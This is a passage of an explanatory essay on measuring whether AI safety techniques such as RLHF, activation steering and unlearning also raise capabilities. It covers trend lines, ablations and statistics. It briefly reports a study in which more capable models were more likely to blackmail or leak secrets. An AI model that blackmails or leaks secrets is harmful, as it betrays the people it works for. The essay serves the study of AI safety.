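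Shi and colleagues' solution is to predict accuracy on the new pictures from both baseline tests at once, which turns the line into a plane:

$$\text{logit}(\text{expected acc}) = w_1\,\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}) + w_2\,\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{YFCC}}) + b$$

The logit is the log-odds, and w₁, w₂ and b are numbers fitted to the models. Across four test sets, the YFCC models' average effective robustness fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. For models trained on LAION, another captioned collection, with LAION pictures as the second baseline test, it fell from 5.96 points to zero. The apparent gain had come from the choice of baseline. But the correction requires knowing what each model trained on. Shi and colleagues note that they can't apply it directly to models with private training data, and most leading language models fall into that group.

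Language models raise the same problem. A capabilities score based on knowledge tests will underrate a model whose developer focused on tool use or programming. On any safety metric that rises with capabilities, that model will seem safer than its score predicts. The trend also depends on which models are included. Among the first 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, more capable ones were more likely to blackmail or leak secrets, but among the 19 they added, the correlation was close to zero (7%). A highly capable model with an average safety score would look like a success against the first group's falling trend but unremarkable in the second group. Chance may explain the difference between the groups.

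Sometimes there is no usable trend line. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to spot tumours in tissue samples from some hospitals and tested them on samples from another. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on the new one. On wildlife photographs, models that started from ImageNet training followed a different line from models trained from scratch. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the trend, so that models with higher standard accuracy do worse on unfamiliar data. Researchers should check that the untreated models lie near a line before measuring a technique's distance from it.

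### Trends that bend

A baseline can change as models improve, as it did on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance (0.5%) on it, while among stronger classifiers, each extra percentage point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A researcher who had fitted the trend line to the weaker classifiers would have expected almost no improvement from later ones, and would have wrongly credited each new network design with a large gain in robustness.

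The steeper trend also changes the assessment of AdvProp, a modified form of adversarial training that raised EfficientNet-B7's score on ImageNet-A by 7.0 points and its ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points. If the ImageNet-A score rises 8 points for each point of accuracy, the accuracy gain alone would account for 5.6 of those 7.0 points. This estimate is rough because Taori and colleagues measured accuracy only on the 200 kinds of object that ImageNet-A covers, but it suggests that most of the improvement was movement along the trend line.

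Ren and colleagues think that ImageNet-A and its language counterpart, ANLI, may once have measured something distinct from capabilities, though both now correlate closely with them. They recommend rechecking correlations whenever developers adopt new training techniques. Trend lines can also change, so a result 7 points above the line is hard to interpret without knowing when the line was fitted and to which models.

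### Distance does not give the capability effect

Even a reliable trend line leaves out the quantity at issue in the dispute over capabilities research. If the line has slope k, adding a technique changes a model's distance from it by

$$\text{change in distance} = \text{safety effect} - k \times \text{capability effect}$$

Technique Q has a safety effect of 7 and a capability effect of 0, so its change relative to the trend line is 7. A technique that took the same model from (60, 48) to (70, 63) would have a safety effect of 15 and a capability effect of 10. With a slope of 0.8, its change relative to the trend line would also be 7, since 15 − 0.8 × 10 = 7. Both techniques meet Hendrycks and Mazeika's weaker standard for differential progress, but only Q meets the stricter one, because it leaves capabilities unchanged.

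The most effective intervention in Taori and colleagues' study was training on far more data, which is also one of the standard ways to make a model more capable. Several of the models that benefited were among the most accurate. Their position above the line shows that they gained more robustness than their accuracy predicted, but it doesn't show that the extra data had no effect on capabilities.

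The problem is worst when the trend is nearly flat. In *HEARSAYBENCH*, which tests how models handle human rights in people's lives, moving from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro adds 0.61 to the Capability score and only 0.11 to the harm score, a slope of about 0.18. Raising Capability by a full point would therefore reduce a technique's distance from the trend line by only 0.18 points. The distance would be almost the same as the safety effect and would barely reflect the large gain in capabilities.

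A model's position before treatment also matters. If it was already 5 points above the line and is 7 points above it afterwards, the technique accounts for only 2 of those points. A researcher needs the untreated model to make this subtraction, and can also use it to measure the technique's effect on capabilities directly, by ablation.

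## How to measure a technique's capability effect by ablation

In an ablation, a researcher trains the same model with and without a technique and compares the results. Because training involves some chance, the estimated effects are differences between averages over several training runs:

$$\text{capability effect} \approx \bar{C}_{\text{with}} - \bar{C}_{\text{without}}, \qquad \text{safety effect} \approx \bar{S}_{\text{with}} - \bar{S}_{\text{without}}$$

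A careful design looks like this:

1. Use the same base model, training data and compute budget for both versions.
2. Train one version with the technique and one without it, and change nothing else.
3. Put equal effort into tuning the settings of each version.
4. Repeat both with several random seeds, which control chance elements of training such as the order of the examples.
5. Score every model on the safety metric and on a broad set of capability tests chosen in advance.
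6. Repeat the comparison at several model sizes.

The compute budget should include whatever the technique uses. Adversarial training, for instance, uses compute to generate attacks. If the treated model gets that compute on top of the normal budget, the comparison mixes the effect of the technique with the effect of more compute.

Equal tuning is easy to neglect because safety researchers spend their time on their own technique, and the untreated version often gets default settings or settings copied from an earlier paper. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which used ablations to find out which inventions had made language models cheaper to train, shows what can go wrong. One of its baselines was an LSTM, the standard type of network for language before the Transformer, which today's language models use. With the settings that earlier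 researchers recommended for dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), a small LSTM had a prediction error of 6.5. Without dropout, its error was 5.9. A researcher who trusted the published settings would have credited any newer design with part of that difference.

Gundlach and colleagues therefore tuned the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters, separately for each design. For their comparisons across sizes, they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes. But they warn that better settings they didn't find could shrink the gaps they measured. For example, researchers long thought that SGD, an older training algorithm, was inherently worse for Transformers than its successor Adam, until later work found settings that nearly closed the gap.

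### Default settings and capability-seeking settings

The design above leaves open which version of the technique to test. Testing it exactly as published shows what happens to a developer who follows the paper. A researcher could instead tune the technique specifically to raise capabilities, to learn how much a developer who cared about nothing else could gain from it. Hendrycks and Mazeika seem to want the second experiment, since they recommend measuring whether a method "can be used to increase general capabilities".

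The measured effect of adversarial training depends on which version is ablated. In ablations on ResNet-50, the standard method lowers accuracy, while AdvProp, a version that Xie and colleagues designed to raise accuracy, raises it slightly.

Most safety papers run only the default-settings experiment, and they use it to check that the technique did not reduce capabilities. Developers need that check to decide whether to adopt the technique, but it does not address the worry that safety research might increase capabilities.

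The capability-seeking experiment has its own problems. Researchers have to decide which adjustments still count as the same technique. Xie's team, for example, added a component that the standard method lacks, and a critic could call the result a new technique. Also, if one search finds no gain, a different search might still find one.

Searching over configurations also produces false gains. If a researcher tries 20 configurations with no real effect, and chance moves each score by about 1 point, the best one will look almost 2 points better than the baseline on average. To avoid this, the researcher should give the untreated version the same number of attempts, then compare the best configuration of each on fresh questions.

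### The X-Risk Sheet

Several of the fifteen questions in the X-Risk Sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire for researchers, concern the balance between safety and capabilities. An ablation can help answer most of these.

| Question, in short | What an ablation can contribute |
|---|---|
| 5. Are the findings very sensitive to training settings, or untested on leading models? | Results after equal tuning, at several sizes |
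| 8. Does the approach trade off strongly against capabilities or economic usefulness? | The size of any loss in capabilities |
| 9. How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | Both effects, measured on the same models |
| 10. How might it hasten general capabilities or existential risks? | The capability-seeking experiment |
| 11. Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on? | Scores on those tasks |
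| 12. Does it improve, or help research towards, general goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency? | Scores on tests of those abilities, but not the help to other research |
| 13. In people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill? | Nothing, since this is about the skill and not the technique |
| 14. Does safety improve along with, or because of, other capabilities? | How much of the safety gain extra capability would explain |

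A "yes" is not conclusive. Hendrycks and Mazeika call a "yes" to question 11 "some evidence—though not decisive evidence" against the claim that the work improves the balance. Question 13 resembles the capabilities correlation but compares people instead of models, and it has the same weakness as a guide to techniques.

"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" includes a completed sheet for the paper that made adversarial training a standard defence. Question 8 is ticked because of the method's costs. The explanation of that question adds that a strong trade-off suggests an approach isn't viable without firm regulation, since companies under competitive pressure will drop it. A technique can therefore be a problem if it raises capabilities a lot, because of the externalities, or if it lowers them a lot, because few developers will use it.

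Under question 10 they noted that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models. But they left questions 11 and 12 unticked because they considered this improvement a one-off with little room for further gains, and because it wasn't part of the paper. So they judged only the version of the method used in the paper, which is a narrower test than their own recommendation implies. A sheet about the method in general would have had to count the other uses.

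### Compute-equivalent gain

A capability effect of 1 point is hard to interpret, because a point may be easy to gain on one test and very hard to gain on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such effects into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement without the technique. They define it in four steps:

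1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute T without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute and the technique.
3. Estimate the compute T′ that a model without the technique would need to match the model that has it.
4. Divide T′ by T.

To estimate T′, a researcher can train untreated models of at least three sizes and fit a curve of performance against compute. Often performance rises by a roughly constant number of points, g, each time compute doubles. The gain is then

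$$\frac{T'}{T} = 2^{\,\text{capability effect}/g}$$

Suppose each doubling of compute adds 2 points of capability and 1.5 points of safety, and a technique adds 1 point of capability and 6 points of safety.

| | Capabilities | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling compute | +2 | +1.5 |
| Adding the technique | +1 | +6 |
| 1.41 times the compute, without the technique | +1 | +0.75 |
| What the technique adds beyond that | 0 | +5.25 |

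The technique's capability effect equals that of half a doubling of compute, or 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41 times as much. Half a doubling would also have added 0.75 points of safety, so 5.25 of the 6 points are differential progress. The trend-line method gives the same answer: the slope is 1.5/2 = 0.75 safety points per capability point, and 6 − 0.75 × 1 = 5.25. Here, though, the line comes from one family of models trained in the same way, so differences between developers can't distort it.

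In this example, the technique meets the weaker standard for differential progress but not the stricter one. It improves safety as much as using 16 times the compute (four doublings) would, but it also improves capabilities as much as using 1.41 times the compute would.

Davidson and colleagues applied the idea to what they call post-training enhancements, such as giving a model tools or better prompts. They had to rely on other people's published results, which often allow only a lower bound on the gain. For example, if a small model with the technique beats an untreated model that took 20 times as much compute to train, the gain is equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. They say they don't have high confidence in individual estimates and describe how the estimates can mislead.

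A large compute-equivalent gain may only mean that extra compute barely improves the test score, so that even a tiny improvement equals an enormous amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve to four mathematics and science tests and estimated that one combination of carefully cleaned training data and majority voting was equivalent to 6 times the compute on one test and 1,200,000 times on another. They thought some of these figures were implausibly high. Many safety metrics don't rise with scale at all, so compute is a poor unit for them too. In those cases the researcher should convert only the capability effect into compute and report the safety effect in its original units.

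The baseline may also be poorly trained. Davidson and colleagues estimated that asking a model to reason step by step was worth about 9 times the compute on school mathematics problems, but they were comparing Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size. With models from another study that were probably better trained, they estimated gains of only 1.2 to 2 times on seven of eight tests, although most of these tests were also less mathematical. The estimate for the eighth was 0.05, which would mean that the technique did great harm. However, the calculation was meaningless because, without step-by-step reasoning, the larger model had scored lower than the smaller one.

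The choice of test matters at least as much. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions and then with RLHF. Davidson and colleagues put its gain at more than 3,900 on people's preferences between answers, more than 130 on three other tests, and nothing on many more. They consider the preference figure too optimistic because the training optimised for those preferences. Even so, a researcher could find a huge capability effect or none, depending on whether they count helpfulness as a general capability or look only at the many unchanged tests. An ablation therefore needs a broad set of tests, and the researcher should choose them, and how to combine them, before seeing the results.

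Some techniques take little computation to train but a lot to run. In one example that Davidson and colleagues collected, a second model rates 100 candidate answers to each mathematics problem and submits the one it rates highest. The gain is more than 26, but answering each question takes about 200 times as much computation. For a fair baseline, the untreated model would use the same amount, for instance by taking a majority vote among many answers.

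### Why "no significant change" isn't "no effect"

Suppose a paper reports that a technique caused no significant change in capabilities, based on a 500-question test on which the models score about 70%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.02$$

or about 2 points. A difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so its 95% confidence interval extends 5.7 points in each direction. Even if the two models tie, the result fits a true gain of 5.7 points. In the example above, where a doubling of compute adds 2 points, that is as much as seven times the compute would bring. The paper has shown very little.

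Researchers can do better without adding questions, because both models answer the same ones. Most questions are easy or hard for both versions, so only the questions on which the two disagree carry information about the difference. Suppose the results are:

| | Treated model right | Treated model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Untreated model right** | 325 | 25 |
| **Untreated model wrong** | 30 | 120 |

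The untreated model gets 350 right and the treated model 355, a gain of 1 point. If b questions go only to the treated model and c only to the untreated one, out of n, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{55 - 0.05}}{500} \approx 0.015$$

That is 1.5 points instead of 2.9, so pairing the answers helps about as much as using nearly four times as many questions. It still isn't enough to detect a 1-point effect. For an 80% chance of detecting one, a paired comparison with this rate of disagreement needs about 8,600 questions, and an unpaired one needs about 33,000 for each model.

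To show that an effect is small, the researcher needs an *equivalence test*. The researcher chooses in advance a margin within which an effect is too small to matter, then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% chance of error.) A natural margin here would be 2 points, the gain from one doubling of compute. The 500-question result fails because its interval runs from −1.4 to 3.4. With 5,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval runs from 0.2 to 1.8, so the result passes.

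The larger test shows a real gain, since the interval excludes zero, but one smaller than a doubling. A significance test alone would show only that capabilities had changed. Statistics can't determine whether 2 points is the right margin. That is a judgment about risk, and a researcher who follows Hendrycks and Mazeika's stricter standard would want a narrower margin.

A developer who wants to know that a technique does not reduce capabilities too much needs the lower end of the interval to be above −2. Someone worried about speeding up AI needs the upper end to be below +2. If a technique raises capabilities by 3 points, with an interval from 2.2 to 3.8, a paper could truthfully say that it preserves capabilities, but the technique would fail the second test, which is the one that matters in the dispute over capabilities research.

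These calculations concern two particular trained models, but a claim about a technique also has to allow for differences between training runs. If true ability varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 1 point, comparing three runs of each version gives a difference with a standard error of about 0.8 points, and adding questions won't reduce it. Few researchers can afford to train a very large model three times, but they can measure the variation on smaller models and use it as a rough guide to how much to trust a single large run.

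### Interactions between components

A technique's effect can depend on what else is in the system, as the effect of adversarial training did on the normalisation layers. To detect such an interaction, a researcher needs four versions: with neither component, with each one alone, and with both. If t is the technique and u the other component, the interaction is

$$\bigl[C(M+t+u) - C(M+u)\bigr] - \bigl[C(M+t) - C(M)\bigr]$$

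and it is zero only if adding t has the same effect with u as without it.

Gundlach and colleagues found large interactions among ordinary improvements to language models. They took a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplied together, the individual gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer, came to 21.7 times. When they compared the complete modern model with the LSTM directly, the gain was 7.9 times.

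They suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine in an otherwise modern car may run far worse than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't fit it. Removing one component from a finished system can therefore exaggerate how much that component contributed. The size of the exaggeration is uncertain. For four changes that researchers made after the first Transformers, the individual estimates predicted a combined gain of 3.55. The measured gain was 1.33 when calculated from fitted curves, but 2.7 when Gundlach and colleagues calculated it from individual training runs.

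A safety technique's published capability effect therefore applies to the particular recipe in which it was measured. Five techniques that each have a capability effect worth 1.1 times the compute may not be worth 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.6 times when combined. The combination could be worth less, as with the Transformer improvements, or more, if some techniques make others more effective. A developer who plans to combine them has to test the combination.

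### Effects that change with scale

The most troublesome finding from Gundlach and colleagues is that an improvement can be much more valuable in large models than in small ones. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, with up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the prediction error L of each design to a curve of the form

$$L - 1.9 = A \cdot T^{-\alpha}$$

where T is training compute and 1.9 is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Setting the two errors equal shows that the compute-equivalent gain of the Transformer grows in proportion to

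$$T^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx T^{0.28}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9. The measured gain was 7.9 at a lenient error target and 29 at a stricter one. By contrast, the four later changes to the Transformer hardly altered the exponent (0.093 with them, 0.089 without), so their value stayed roughly constant as compute grew.

If a safety technique's capability gain grew with scale at the same rate as the Transformer's, a test on a small model would badly underestimate it. The technique whose effect was worth 1.41 times the compute, for example, would be worth nearly 10 times the compute in a model trained with 1,000 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms might hurt performance at small scales but improve it at larger ones. AdvProp showed a mild version of this pattern, helping larger image networks more than smaller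 ones.

It isn't known how common such effects are among safety techniques, and the extrapolations are sensitive to the exponents used. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations they considered were equivalent to 3,360 times the compute at 2023 budgets. When they made the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. The earlier *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted models to historical data and concluded that changes in the exponents had contributed little to algorithmic progress.

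*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that if progress depends on scale, the capability gained at a given compute budget could be substantially larger at larger budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats algorithmic progress so far as mostly biased towards large scales, and considers an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until developers have enough compute to use them. In that case a small-scale ablation would find no capability effect, however many questions and seeds the researcher used.

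Repeating the ablation at three or more model sizes is a partial remedy. The researcher can fit one curve to the treated models and another to the untreated models, then check whether the curves run parallel or move apart. This takes several times as much compute as a single comparison, and academic groups can't run it at the largest sizes. A sensible paper would state the range of sizes it tested and claim nothing beyond it.

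Scale also makes the choice of baseline more important. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models with a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each piece of text. The design's compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. To test whether a safety technique would advance capabilities today, the untreated version should follow the recipe that developers currently use, because a comparison with an outdated baseline would count progress the field has already made as part of the technique's effect.

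### Exemptions in proposals to slow AI

This measurement would matter a great deal if governments limited capabilities research but not safety research, because somebody would have to tell them apart. Proposals to control the pace of AI development became prominent in 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, requests government support for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't name any research that would be exempt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes legislation with five principles, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

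*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest treatment of safety research. Its simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on running models for customers. Taken literally, that would leave no compute for safety experiments either. Another option reserves, for example, at least 70% of compute for customers and at least 25% for safety research.

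They would require companies to publish all code and outputs from the reserved compute, with limited exceptions, so that auditors wouldn't need a test to separate safety from capabilities work. Companies would have little reason to develop capabilities that their rivals could copy at once, and outsiders could spot flagrant abuse. The government would also measure the capabilities of frontier models and adjust the minimum shares if progress was too fast.

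An exemption based on ablations would be more precise but harder to run. A regulator would have to fix the capability tests, the margin, the model sizes and the baseline recipe, and decide whether to judge a technique by its default settings or by the largest capability gain anyone can get from it. A company could also withhold its own experiments that use the technique to seek capability gains. Lifland and colleagues' rule avoids these problems, but it could still count a technique with a modest capability effect towards the safety quota, as long as the company published it.

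## What ablations of safety techniques have found

The ablations below mostly test a technique with its default settings. Some teams looked for settings that would avoid losing capability, but none tried to find out how much capability its technique could add. The results are therefore better evidence of how much safety techniques reduce capability than of whether they speed up AI.

### The alignment tax

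The *alignment tax* is the capability that a model loses when developers align it. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* for perhaps the simplest alignment technique, a prompt. Their 4,600-word prompt contained fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The model reads them before each question and tends to answer in the same way. The prompt doesn't change the network's parameters, so it is the only difference between the versions with and without it.

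The team tested seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt made them better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless of two responses. It also made their writing less toxic, and when the opening text was toxic, the improvement grew with model size. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones.

The prompt's effect on capabilities depended on the model's size and the test. On two tests of writing Python code, it made the smaller models significantly worse but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models noticeably better. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly, by an amount that hardly varied with size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores much more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues think the prompt confused the small models. They also warn that stronger interventions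 might reduce capabilities more.

### RLHF at different sizes

RLHF is a stronger intervention because it changes the parameters. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied it to models in the same range of sizes. Crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between two responses at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful response, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The team trained a preference model to score the helpful choices above their alternatives and the harmful choices below theirs, and used its scores as the reward for training the assistant.

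To measure capabilities, Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy on seven tests, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge. When the prompt included no worked examples, RLHF lowered the scores of the small models and raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models, a gain they call an alignment bonus. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the two large models did about as well with RLHF as without it.

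The gain from RLHF disappears when the prompt includes worked examples, perhaps because both solve the same problem. A base model continues text, and without examples it may not answer a question in the required format. If this explanation is right, RLHF mostly made existing abilities easier to use.

The coding results fit this reading. RLHF improved the large models' programming even though the feedback contained almost no code. The team tried ten combinations of sampling settings on the largest model with and without RLHF, and the RLHF version's best result was still better. But a base coding model with a couple of code examples in its prompt did slightly better than the RLHF version, and RLHF gave no advantage when the prompt contained buggy code. A developer who already prompted the base model well would have gained no programming ability from RLHF.

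Bai and colleagues point out that researchers who study only small models could draw the wrong conclusions about large ones. They are also cautious about the trend itself, because they collected the feedback using 52-billion-parameter models and it may have suited large models better.

Other researchers have mostly found losses in capability. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) used RLHF on chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and reports a severe alignment tax on a collection of language tasks. The tax shrank when the reward depended on the type of request. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Merging models was their best remedy, but a slight loss remained.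 The large models that Bai's team trained are a counterexample to the survey's definition of the tax as something that safety training "will inevitably" cause.

### Preferences and academic tests

The same technique can look like a large capability gain or a small loss, depending on the measure. The clearest case is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI trained it in three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters), using demonstrations and preferences from paid contractors.

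The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the largest GPT-3 model's about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt to help it follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's, so by this measure RLHF improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

Academic tests gave a different picture. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt.

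| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (passages that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Ordinary RLHF lowered scores by 18 points on SQuAD and 13 on translation. To reduce the drop, Ouyang and colleagues mixed the reinforcement learning with further training on the kind of text that GPT-3 had originally learned from. This doubled the training time but removed most of the losses. The recovery was less complete when prompts included no worked examples, with SQuAD still falling from 64.3 to 59.9. They also tried a simpler fix, a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model,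 but even 100 times the default penalty didn't restore the scores.

This search for settings that preserve capability was meant to show that RLHF is practical for developers. Ouyang and colleagues worry that a high alignment tax would tempt developers to leave highly capable systems unaligned. They put the training compute for the largest InstructGPT at under 2% of GPT-3's.

The conflict between measures is especially clear for the small InstructGPT model. People preferred its answers to those of the large GPT-3, even though it scored at least 11 points lower on each of the first four tests in the table. If helpfulness counts as a general capability, InstructGPT was therefore a large capability advance. But Ren and colleagues base their capabilities score on twelve tests that are closer to those in the table, where the effect is small and mixed.

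Among the arguments that Ren and colleagues collect against alignment research is that people prefer smarter models, so training on preferences must make models generally smarter. InstructGPT is evidence against this, at least for RLHF as OpenAI did it then. Preferences rose enormously without a matching rise in academic scores. (RLHF may also have changed how fast the whole industry moved, which an ablation can't measure.)

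The size of the safety effect is also uncertain, because it varies with the prompt. With one prompt, the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose from 25.1% for GPT-3 to 68.9% for InstructGPT with the pretraining mix. With another, which included instructions to avoid common myths and to answer "I have no comment" unless certain, the share rose only from 24.2% to 31.5%.

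### Steering a model towards the truth

InstructGPT became more truthful as one result of a broad change, whereas *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) aimed at truthfulness directly, without retraining the model. It started from a finding about LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model. A simple classifier that read the network's internal activations could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than the model gave true answers itself, so the model seemed to hold information that it wasn't using.

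Their technique works in four steps:

1. Feed the model questions from TruthfulQA with true and false answers, and record the activations of each attention head (a component that passes information between words).
2. Train a classifier on each head and keep the 48 heads that best separate true from false.
3. For each of these heads, find the direction θ that leads from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones.
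4. Whenever the model writes a word, push each chosen head's activation h along that direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

σ is the standard deviation of activations along θ, and α is the strength of the push, which the team set to 15. If the push is too strong, the model answers "I have no comment" to everything, which is truthful but useless. The push adds almost no computation.

| Measure | LLaMA-7B | With the intervention |
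|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, answers both true and informative | 30.5% | 43.5% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 25.7% | 25.9% |
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| MMLU | 35.7% | 40.2% |
| Error in predicting ordinary web text (lower is better) | 2.16 | 2.48 |

On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that other researchers had trained to follow instructions, the share of answers that were both true and informative doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%.

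The gains on the three question-answering tests look like an improvement in capabilities. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so the model's margin over guessing rose from about 11 points to 15. Li and colleagues used the directions and settings they had found on TruthfulQA and didn't tune them for these tests. Someone who tuned the push to raise MMLU might gain more.

There are reasons to discount the gains. Li and colleagues think the MMLU score probably rose partly because its questions resemble TruthfulQA's. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, they had GPT-4 write a plausible false answer and checked whether the model gave the true one a higher probability. This test is close to the skill the intervention targets, and it doesn't measure whether the model can produce an answer unaided.

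Meanwhile, the model got worse at predicting text, the task it was originally trained for. Its error rose by 0.32, which means the probability it gives to the correct next token fell by about 27% on average. Gundlach and colleagues measured the value of new model designs by this kind of error, and by their measure the technique made LLaMA-7B much less capable. So the same technique can raise or lower the same model's measured capabilities, depending on the test.

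The measured effect also depends on the baseline. Putting worked examples from TruthfulQA in the prompt raised the share of true and informative answers to 49.5%, more than the intervention did alone. Using both raised it to 51.4%, so for a developer who already used such a prompt, the intervention added about 2 points instead of 13.

Hendrycks and a co-author anticipated part of this result in a post about research directions in AI safety. They recommend working on honesty rather than truthfulness, which usually includes accuracy. But they add that even lie detection might bring out more advanced abilities by uncovering a model's hidden knowledge. The intervention is a small example of this, since LLaMA-7B answered more questions correctly without being taught any new facts.

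### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some safety techniques are meant to reduce capability in one area, which raises the question of how much they reduce it in others. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the test of hazardous knowledge discussed earlier, along with CUT, a method for making a model unlearn such knowledge.

CUT fine-tunes a model on two kinds of text. On text about dangerous topics, it pushes the model's activations in the direction they move when the prompt calls the model a novice in the subject instead of an expert. On ordinary Wikipedia text, it penalises any change in the activations. The researchers weight this penalty according to how much loss of general ability they will accept.

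| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B with CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| Zephyr-7B with SCRUB, an older method | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% | 7.09 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B with CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% | 7.11 |

The first three columns of scores show accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%. CUT brought both models close to guessing on the hazardous questions and lowered their MMLU scores by 1.5 and 3.9 points. An ordinary model that knew so little biology would probably be close to guessing on MMLU too, so almost all of the change is away from the trend line. The larger model lost more, but one model at each size, from different developers, isn't enough to establish that the loss grows with size.

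An average over many subjects can hide a large loss in a few of them. Zephyr-7B kept its scores in college biology and college computer science, but fell sharply in virology and computer security. MMLU has 57 subjects, so if each counts equally, a model that falls from 58.5% to guessing in one of them loses only about 0.6 points overall. A medical school might give virology far more weight than the average does. The WMDP team didn't try to remove knowledge of chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the harm to general capabilities.

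Someone with access to a model's weights can also train unlearned knowledge back in, a weakness that these scores don't capture. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite a series of studies in which a few hundred training steps or fewer undid such safeguards, and they tried instead to keep the knowledge out from the start by filtering the model's training text.

The experiment in *Deep Ignorance* comes closer than most to a careful ablation. It compares several models with the same 6.9-billion-parameter design, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from unfiltered data. For the others, a filter flagged documents containing two or more terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version, used in the last stage of training, passed the flagged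 documents to a classifier, which let many of them back in. Filtering used less than 1% of the compute for training, so the extra compute doesn't distort the comparison.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models scored low on hazardous biology, with "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities". The models also resisted 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. They could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

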